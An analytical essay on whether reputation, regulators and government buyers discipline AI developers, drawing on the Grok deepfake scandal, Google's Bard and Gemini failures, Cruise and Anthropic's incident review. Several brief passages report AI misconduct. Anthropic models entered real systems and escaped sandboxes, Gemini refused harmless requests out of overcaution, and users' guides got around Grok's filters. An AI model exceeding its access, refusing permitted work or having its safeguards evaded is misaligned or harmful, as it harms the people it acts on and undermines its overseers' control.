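A brand may be a better guide to a company's slower-changing habits, such as how it tests, what it admits and how fast it repairs faults, than to its next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. But it also gives separate arguments based on how the company trained the new models and how they performed in tests, and it warns that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Buyers therefore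 also need more than a developer's past record to judge a new model.

Anthropic's handling of its cybersecurity incidents gives buyers evidence about its habits, some of it unflattering. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had entered real systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff discovered only in August, after they noticed the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and published its account of the error. The company was candid about the error, but taking about seven months to find the case reflects less well on its ability to notice incidents.

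Anthropic's models also improved quickly on the sandbox measure in the five months between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, whether through a deliberate fix or other changes in training. A buyer could reasonably infer that a known fault might not last long, but that would not have protected anyone who gave Mythos 5 access to sensitive files in June.

However, candour can damage a developer's reputation. Anthropic ran the sandbox test and reported the 39% itself. A developer whose models behaved just as badly but that never ran the test would have no such figure associated with it.

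## What regulators and government buyers did

Customers rely largely on what a developer publishes, but a regulator can order the company to hand over its records. Governments also buy AI and can switch suppliers. In late December 2025, people began using Grok to undress strangers in photographs. Regulators in several countries opened cases against Elon Musk's companies within weeks, but the US government continued to adopt the chatbot.

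### From headlines to a legal case

Official actions differ greatly in how much they affect a company, though news reports often call any of them a crackdown. An investigation mostly takes up lawyers' time. A finding that the company broke the law is more serious, and regulators usually publish a provisional one first so that the company can reply. A binding order forces the company to change its product. The company may appeal a fine and keep the case in court for years. Some regulators can also withdraw a company's permission to operate.

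Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain its actions, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom says in its public record of the case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), that the investigation followed "widespread reports" about Grok.

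Publicity probably prompted Ofcom to act. X's duties on illegal content had applied since March 2025, but Ofcom had never issued a notice accusing X or xAI of breaking the law over AI-made intimate images. It confirmed this in *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom of information request.

Other governments moved just as fast in the first week of January, according to LexisNexis' *How Grok pushed deepfake “nudification” mainstream* (2026). India's IT ministry told X to remove sexualised content and report back within 72 hours, and demanded a review of Grok's safeguards. Malaysia's regulator announced an investigation and said it would summon X's representatives. France extended an existing criminal investigation of X to cover claims that people were using Grok to make child pornography. X admitted to "safeguard lapses", while Musk blamed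 bad users.

### Blocks, investigations and one finding

A few governments went further and blocked access to Grok. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists seven countries whose governments investigated the chatbot, demanded removals or temporarily blocked it: the UK, France, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the Philippines. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by early February, after the company gave assurances about its safeguards. The blocks took users away from Grok immediately, without a long investigation, but they ended before anyone could tell whether the safeguards would last.

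The three best-documented investigations had produced no fine over the images by the dates shown here:

| Authority | Case opened | Finding | Order or fine | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | 12 January | None | None | Open but narrower, 14 October |
| European Commission | 26 January | None | None | Undecided, 3 December |
| Privacy commissioner (Canada) | January | Companies broke privacy law, 11 June | No power to impose either | Companies still not complying, 11 June |

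On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services such as X, where users share content with each other. Ofcom warned that the law restricts action against standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom therefore had the least power over the separate Grok app, which xAI's first restriction mostly didn't cover.

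In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles complaints about it. It set aside the duties to protect children from other harmful material after X fixed a fault that had let some accounts without age verification see pornography. X did so as soon as Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom notes that the fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. The press had not been asking for this repair, and the question that prompted the investigation remained open.

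If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site or to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw. But Ofcom's online safety director told a parliamentary committee that it can begin that court process only while a breach is continuing (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). A temporary block during an investigation requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. A company can therefore avoid a block by fixing the fault before the court acts, so the threat of a block encourages repairs but gives the company little reason to prevent the next fault.

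The EU's case deals more directly with how a company releases new features. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will examine whether X did this for Grok and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions. If the Commission made X write such a report before each major addition, that would be a lasting change in practice.

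X's existing risk reports give the Commission usable evidence. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle studied the three annual reports X had produced. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), she found that none of them mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites an estimate that users created with Grok, and spread, at least 23,000 such images. According to reports of internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

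X changed its first restriction under pressure from European regulators before they had made any findings, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. The Commission still opened its case, and an official said the new measures had not convinced it.

Of the three, only Canada has made a finding. The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reported that the privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found both xAI and X had broken the law. He said they had launched the image tool without adequate safeguards, and cited researchers who counted well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour at one point. Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend the tool until they had fixed it. They took some other measures but refused to suspend it, and he had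 no power to order a suspension or fine them. The government has promised a law to give him those powers, after two earlier attempts failed to pass.

Data protection authorities instead asked whether Grok could lawfully use people's photographs in this way at all. Italy's authority issued a warning in January. In February, Britain's authority and Ireland's, which leads on X for the whole EU, each opened a formal investigation. A ruling against X on this ground could have broader consequences than a ruling on harmful posts, because it would concern how the company designed the tool as well as how quickly it removed the results.

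French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March report in *Le Monde* that Vergnolle links to. No court has confirmed this. But Grok's downloads roughly doubled during the scandal, so an executive who cared only about growth would have had less reason than usual to end it.

### The €120 million fine

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, before the Grok scandal began, so the fine was not a response to it. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission opened the case in December 2023 and found three breaches: X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were genuine, its public record of advertisements was inadequate, and it did not give researchers proper access to data.

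The rest of this case shows how a finding, a payment and a change in conduct can come apart:

- 16 February 2026: X, X.AI Holdings and Musk filed three separate court challenges, according to Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*.
- By 19 March: X had paid the fine, as TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported. A company that appeals has to pay or provide a financial guarantee, so payment was no admission of fault.
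- Mid-July: the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches. In the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), it said the plan would help researchers monitor the platform's risks. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) adds that X has six months to carry it out, with an independent audit.
- 24 September: the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's challenge in court.

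Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Justice Department accused the Commission of overreach against American companies. It was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months. In July it had sought to join a lawsuit over xAI's allegedly illegal use of gas turbines to power a data centre. A company with such support may reasonably expect foreign regulators to hesitate, although the Commission said it would defend the fine.

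The checkmark case took almost two years from opening to fine. At the same pace, the Commission would decide about Grok in January 2028, but it could take longer. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and did not announce its provisional finding of a breach over scam advertisements until 3 December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that a confirmed breach can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

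Delay reduces a fine's deterrent effect only modestly. At an interest rate of 10%, a fine that is certain to come in three years still costs the company about 75% of what it would cost today. Doubt about whether the fine will come matters more. If X thinks there is only a one-in-four chance of a fine in three years, the expected cost falls to about 19% of what a certain fine would cost today.

SpaceX, the parent company of X and xAI, has told investors that it estimates its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

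### Grok's government contracts

The US government was buying Grok while regulators abroad investigated it. On 15 July 2025, a week after Grok praised Hitler, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had chosen xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to help develop AI for national security work, with each award worth up to $200 million. Contracts of that size take longer than a week to arrange, so officials had probably settled on xAI before the posts, but they did not consider the posts serious enough to stop the award.

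Among civilian buyers, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had planned to offer Grok to government staff. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that the GSA dropped the plan after the Hitler posts, and later that the White House had told the agency to bring Grok back. In September the GSA announced an agreement that let agencies use Grok for 42 cents each over 18 months. The incident lost xAI a government customer for less than three months, and political support seems to have brought the loss to an end. The agreement involved hardly any revenue and was worth more to xAI as an endorsement and a way into the government market.

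The pattern was similar after the image scandal. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks. The Pentagon added it to its AI portal, GenAI.mil, on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal serves 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The seven-month wait does not look like a penalty for the images, because ChatGPT joined on the same day.

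The Pentagon checked the product for data security rather than for what it might say or generate. *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the government versions of Grok and ChatGPT received accreditation for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. A chatbot could pass this kind of check and still praise Hitler or digitally undress a stranger in a photo. The Pentagon's staff are also unlikely to be the victims of such images, so its indifference fits the finding that companies lose little when their products harm third parties.

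Outsiders know little about the terms of these deals. Biddle (2026) explains in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the news site The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with the four developers. A contract that let the Pentagon cancel after a serious incident would give a developer a financial reason to protect its reputation, but only if the developer believed the Pentagon would use the clause.

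Anthropic's experience shows that the Pentagon will drop a supplier. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The cause was the dispute over military uses, not a model failure. A developer looking at what happened to Anthropic and xAI would conclude that the Pentagon punishes a supplier more readily for restricting use than for a public scandal. A different administration might behave differently, so government purchasing is an unreliable source of discipline.

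### Which new rules came from incidents

Incidents can also lead governments to change the law, which affects careful and careless developers alike. The clearest candidate is the EU's ban on "nudification" tools, which create intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026) and also covers child sexual abuse material. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), companies may not offer an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate technical safeguards against producing such material. The ban is therefore relevant to general chatbots like Grok as well as to dedicated nudification apps. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

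The timing suggests that Grok prompted the ban. The Commission's November 2025 package of amendments to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contained no such ban. Legislators added one in 2026, after the scandal. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who led work on the package. Campaigners had complained about nudification apps for years, so the scandal may have mainly made an existing concern more urgent.

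Enforcement will be harder against small and obscure websites than against xAI. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping the banned apps off their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new rule, given that it had not yet enforced the DSA against Grok.

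Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company just for refusing to supply information. The AI Act of 2024 set these powers and their starting date, so neither the Grok incidents nor the agent incidents of 2026 can have caused them. The powers avoid a weakness of the British law, because they apply to the company that provides the model whether or not it also runs a social network.

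In the United States, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Grok praised Hitler. Both bills responded to fears about what advanced AI might do, and both passed before the image scandal.

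| Rule | Maximum fine | Maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover | Did an AI incident prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | 7% of turnover or €35 million | €700 million | Very probably, the Grok images |
| EU powers over model providers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | €300 million | No |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | No single incident |
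| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation | No single incident |

The American fines are too small to deter a frontier developer. The incident reports could matter more, but SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fake nudes would not qualify, and many of the 2026 agent incidents probably wouldn't either.

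California also exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries, so officials will learn which developer had an incident but customers won't. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report honestly, while also protecting the reputations of those with the worst records.

### What happened to Cruise

Regulators could sanction the robotaxi company Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), by withdrawing the permit it needed to put its cars on the road. No chatbot developer faces this kind of sanction. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

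California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said the company had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

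Bad press alone had no comparable effect. Cruise's cars had blocked traffic and obstructed fire engines for months, and San Francisco officials had objected loudly, but another state regulator still allowed the company to expand its paid service in August 2023. The Department of Motor Vehicles then made Cruise halve its fleet after a crash with a fire engine, but the rest kept running until October.

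Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, because each month without permits meant high costs and almost no income. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report about the crash, and $112,500 to a state regulator. These fines totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a company into which GM had put more than $10 billion.

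The power to withdraw permission also shifts the burden of proof to the company. Ofcom must show that X broke the law before it can impose a penalty, and X can keep operating during the investigation, so delay favours X. Cruise had to satisfy the regulator before it could drive again, so delay hurt it. A permit also makes it riskier to hide an incident. Cruise depended on a regulator that expected to see the whole video, whereas a chatbot developer that says little about a failure may never face questions.

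GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, fourteen months after the crash, and blamed the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, had kept its California permits and continued to grow. The suspension of Cruise's permit gave Waymo time to pull ahead, so it probably contributed to GM's decision, though it was not the only cause. The suspension also kept most of the damage on the company that had caused the crash, which is hard to do when the public blames AI in general.

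Governments could not simply copy this system for chatbots. Robotaxis operate in particular cities, where officials can count their crashes, whereas a general-purpose model answers millions of unrelated requests across the world, and suspending it would hurt businesses that had done nothing wrong. The blocks on Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines were the nearest equivalent, but those countries are a small part of its business. The EU's new power to restrict a model's access to its market would matter much more if the Commission used it.

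### Whether this counts as reputational discipline

The sanctions themselves are separate from reputational damage. Economists subtract fines before they calculate a reputational penalty, and even a company the public admires has to obey an order.

Publicity influences which cases regulators open and how soon. Ofcom acted on Grok within days because the story was widely reported. A developer that expects a scandal to attract investigators has a reason to avoid one, even if its customers would forgive it. Publicity can also lead regulators to pursue the wrong cases, since an embarrassing failure draws more attention than a dangerous one the public hasn't seen.

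X's record suggests that it responds more to legal enforcement than to reputational damage. The image scandal caused worldwide outrage and led to a clear official finding in Canada, but the commissioner could not compel changes and the companies kept the tool running. The misleading checkmarks caused far less anger, but the Commission could impose a fine, and X paid it and submitted a plan to correct the breaches. The comparison is imperfect, because redesigning a checkmark costs less than suspending a popular feature.

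If Shapira is right, official findings should also influence customers. Dufresne's finding was unusually clear about the missing safeguards, but the Pentagon added Grok to its portal eleven weeks later.

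## What Google and xAI changed afterwards

Google and xAI have each had several embarrassing failures, so we can check whether they kept the promises they made after each one and whether similar failures became rarer. Google has the better record, although it also sped up its releases. xAI fixed specific faults in 2025 but had its largest scandal at the end of that year.

### Google after the Bard error

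On the day of the sell-off in February 2023, a Google spokesman said the Bard error showed the importance of rigorous testing. The company promised to combine its own tests with feedback from outside "trusted testers", according to the Reuters story in TechCentral.

Google then tested Bard on a large scale. A week after the sell-off, Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each trying out the chatbot, and managers asked them to rewrite its bad answers. Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In a memo that day, Pichai thanked the 80,000 employees who had helped test it. If each spent two hours, they would have done 160,000 hours of testing in about five weeks.

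It is less clear that the test results affected the launch date. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one employee had called Bard a "pathological liar" in internal discussions, and that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled her staff's assessment that the chatbot was not ready. She replied that senior managers had made the decision and had approved only a limited, experimental launch. Google started with a waiting list, but on 10 May, three months after the error, it dropped the list and opened Bard to about 180 countries.

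Google also reorganised its research to move faster. On 20 April it announced that it would merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Pichai said the merger would significantly accelerate the company's progress in AI. The combined laboratory released the first Gemini models that December.

Google was already hurrying to release AI products before the error. The *New York Times* reported in January 2023 that the company was planning more than 20 AI products for the year and considering a "green lane" to shorten its ethics reviews. Google had also reportedly brought back its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to speed up the work. Competition from ChatGPT was therefore probably enough to explain the faster releases, even without the share fall. The fall gave managers another reason to continue and no reason to slow down, because investors had complained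 mainly that Google was behind Microsoft. Alphabet's shares rose about 4% on 10 May, when the company presented a long list of AI products.

Similar failures recurred. In May 2024, the AI summaries in Google's search results included advice to put glue on pizza and eat a small rock every day. Google said it had tested the feature extensively before launch. It then made more than a dozen technical changes. In February 2025, two years after the Bard error, a Google Super Bowl advertisement showed Gemini writing that Gouda accounts for 50–60% of the world's cheese consumption. Google replaced the sentence, though a manager defended the original by pointing out that several websites gave the same figure.

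All language models sometimes give false answers, so a few more do not show that Google stopped testing. The Gouda error is harder to excuse, because an employee could have caught it by checking one sentence before the advertisement came out, and the same check would have prevented the Bard error.

### How Gemini came to draw false history

The Gemini images of February 2024 came from a safeguard that Google had applied too widely. An image model trained on pictures from the internet tends to copy their imbalances, so a request for a doctor may produce mostly white men. To correct this, a developer can train the model to vary the people it draws, or add an instruction such as "show a range of ethnicities" to each request before the model receives it.

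In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. This works for a request such as "someone walking a dog", which leaves the person's ethnicity open, but Google had not taught the system to recognise requests that already determine who should be in the picture. MobileSyrup reported that Gemini drew racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and added non-white people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers.

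Raghavan said the model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended. Besides producing false pictures, it refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

Because a safeguard caused the incident, managers could conclude either that they should test safeguards more carefully before a launch or that they should use fewer of them.

### The six-month pause

Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on Thursday 22 February, the same week the images went viral, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported. The next day, Raghavan promised that the company would improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on, but he would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

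On 27 February, Pichai told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said the feature would return within weeks, but it took six months. On 28 August, Google began letting users generate pictures of people again with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users working in English. The new version would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of children.

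The pause is the best evidence that embarrassment changed Google's conduct. No regulator had ordered it. Google went without a popular feature for half a year while rivals offered one, then restored it with tighter limits. The same fault has not caused another scandal of that size, so the fix seems to have worked.

Google later either relaxed or failed to enforce one of its limits. Raghavan had written in 2024 that Google tuned the feature to avoid depicting real people. But by January 2026, the creator of a widely shared fake image about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, said he had made it with Google's Nano Banana Pro, according to Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal*. *Wired* had also found people using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make sexualised images of others without their consent.

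Google's launch processes are internal, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it kept its promise to improve them, but they can see when it publishes safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published the card about three weeks later, and several AI policy experts complained that it contained little detail about safety.

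Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the document when the model became generally available, but anyone could already use the model. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety and transparency commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

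In 2025 Google was willing to release a model before publishing its model card, so customers had to decide whether to trust the model without seeing the test results. The delay does not show that Google skipped the tests, and the improvement in testing that Pichai promised may have been real.

### Grok's failures in 2025

xAI's failures came much closer together. The table draws mainly on Czopek, who collected the first four incidents and the company's explanations.

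| Date in 2025 | What happened | xAI's explanation | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee who had come from OpenAI changed the prompt, thinking it would help | Reversed the change |
| Mid-May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes | Someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt | Published the prompts, required review of changes and promised constant monitoring |
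| Mid-May | Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed about 6 million Jews | The same unauthorised change | No separate fix |
| 8 July | Grok praised Hitler | Old code in an update made Grok copy extremist posts | Removed the code and promised to publish the new prompt |
| Mid-July | The new Grok 4 gave its surname as "Hitler" and searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own | The model had searched the web for answers about itself | Changed the prompt |

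xAI's response in May was the most ambitious of the year. It put Grok's system prompt on GitHub, where anyone could read it, and said that employees would no longer be able to change it without review. Publishing the prompt went further than many rivals had gone, and it had an effect. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims. *The Verge* found the change and reported it on 7 July, a day before Grok praised Hitler.

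Publishing the prompt therefore gave the public a warning, but it did not make xAI act on that warning. The review requirement did not help either, because it guarded against unauthorised changes by employees, whereas the July update was official and Musk had announced it himself. xAI had fixed the cause it named in May, but it had not addressed the broader risk that a small change to Grok's instructions could cause extreme behaviour.

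xAI's July apology was unusually frank. The company called Grok's behaviour "horrific" and said old code had made the chatbot susceptible to extremist posts on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI also suspended Grok's ability to post and promised to publish its new system prompt, as JNS reported. That was largely a repetition of the promise from May.

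xAI went ahead with launching Grok 4 the day after the Hitler posts. It had planned the launch before the incident, so it was not trying to distract attention, but a company that took the posts as a warning about its testing might have waited. Experts told Czopek that Grok's instructions and training material had probably contributed to the hate speech, and both causes seemed likely to persist in the new model.

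In November, Grok generated text in French that said the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Six months earlier, xAI had blamed one unauthorised change for Grok output that cast doubt on the Holocaust.

xAI also had an early warning of the image scandal. In August 2025, it launched an image and video tool with a "Spicy" mode. A reporter for *The Verge* found that it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift although the reporter had not asked for nudity, but xAI kept the mode.

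### The image scandal

Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced in December and January differ widely. Indicator reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours. That appears to be a mistake for 6,700 an hour, since the count that Canada's privacy commissioner cited was well over 6,000 an hour. The Jerusalem Post reported another estimate, about 3 million images in 11 days, which works out at about 11,000 an hour. At 6,700 a day, the 11-day total would have been only about 74,000.

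Many of the images were plainly abusive. Users had Grok put a bikini on the body of a woman whom an immigration agent had just killed, and a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor. Other images had no victim, such as those of some adult performers who, according to Indicator, asked Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention.

xAI tightened its limits in stages. On 9 January, about two weeks after the surge began, X restricted some of the image features to paying users. Payment details make users easier to identify, which may deter some of them, but the restriction also turned the feature into something that xAI charged for. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

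These curbs worked on X, where the images were most visible, but in early February Reuters found that the Grok chatbot still produced such images on request. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, according to Clubic. xAI then removed the links that *Wired* had found, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported, but this did not address images that no journalist had found.

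xAI seems to have worked hardest on the part of the problem that the public could see, as one would expect from a company that was protecting its reputation and otherwise didn't care much about the harm. Technical difficulty may also be part of the explanation, because users keep finding new wordings that get past filters.

Musk's conduct suggests the scandal worried him little. CNN reported that the scandal had followed a meeting at which he expressed frustration about limits on Grok's images and videos. On 7 and 8 January he published or shared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's growth and features, according to Indicator. In 2024 he had called biased answers from Google's Gemini "extremely alarming".

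### xAI's defence

The company mainly argues that the people who requested the images are responsible for them. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of children produced by Grok. That denial did not cover images of people in underwear or bikinis, which made up many of the images at issue.

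SpaceX gives a fuller defence in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The company says it devotes significant resources to developing and testing its AI but may not be able to find every fault in advance. It lists safeguards such as automated filters, human review, age controls and labels on some images, and says it will defend itself vigorously against the lawsuits over Grok's images.

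xAI apologised in July, published its prompts and imposed new limits in January. In the image scandal, users needed no unusual trick. They asked for the images openly, in public replies, and Grok produced them for about two weeks before the first restriction. Other companies' chatbots have also produced sexualised images of real people, and no developer can anticipate every request, but xAI could have tested this kind of request before launch with little effort.

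SpaceX also told investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode might produce more irreverent and harsher results, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reported that the company said "Spicy" mode brought heightened risks, including explicit content and harm to the company's reputation. Securities law encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, so the warning doesn't mean SpaceX expected this harm, but it does show that managers had considered the danger to the company's reputation and still thought "Spicy" mode worth offering.

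### What investors paid

xAI had no trouble raising money during the scandal. On 6 January 2026 it announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than its target of $15 billion. Investors had probably agreed to most of this before the images became news, so the amount says little about how they reacted.

Some of the money invested in xAI after the news came from other companies that Musk runs, which are unlikely to punish xAI for a scandal because he runs it too. Tesla agreed on 16 January to invest about $2 billion in xAI. After the Hitler posts in July 2025, reports emerged that SpaceX would also invest $2 billion.

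SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters. That was slightly more than the roughly $230 billion the press had reported for the January funding round, so the price shows no reputational penalty. But SpaceX's filing describes the two companies as under common control. Musk was in effect on both sides of the sale, so the price is weaker evidence than one negotiated by two independent companies would be. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described the owner of xAI and X as saddled with billions of dollars in debt, with scant revenue and growing regulatory scrutiny.

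Independent investors could respond in June, when SpaceX raised $75 billion in its first public sale of shares. Trading began on 12 June, the same week that *Wired* published its findings about Grok's website. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the US securities regulator that the company had left out important facts about xAI, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The group objected that SpaceX had omitted the departure of xAI's co-founders. Half of the original 12 had left by February, though Reuters did not link their departures to the scandal.

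By 4 August, SpaceX's shares had fallen by about half from their June peak. They closed that day at $125.33, about 7% below their IPO price of $135 (Axios, *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, 2026). Fortune (2026) attributed the fall partly to investors' worry that Musk had oversold the prospects of space travel and Grok. That worry concerns whether Grok will succeed as a business, and may be unrelated to the images of undressed strangers.

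Revenue shows no obvious penalty either. SpaceX's AI division, which includes X as well as Grok, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, when the scandal peaked. That was 13% more than a year earlier. The division's operating loss grew from $936 million to $2.5 billion, mainly because it spent far more on research and development. The figures do not separate Grok's revenue from X's advertising and other income, so growth in one could hide a decline in another.

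The division's revenue rose to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, but much of the increase probably came from Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic had agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). If Anthropic paid the full price in June, that payment would account for about 70% of the division's growth since the first quarter.

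The contract illustrates why owning data centres gives a developer little reason to behave well. xAI's computers are valuable to Anthropic whatever people think of Grok. Anthropic could in theory demand better conduct, because it can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, but if it did so it would have to find the computing capacity elsewhere.

### What SpaceX set aside for lawsuits

SpaceX has not published an estimate of what Grok's images will cost it in court. Clubic reported a figure of more than €460 million, but this appears to be a conversion of the $530 million in SpaceX's filing, which the company had set aside at the end of 2025 for losses in all its lawsuits.

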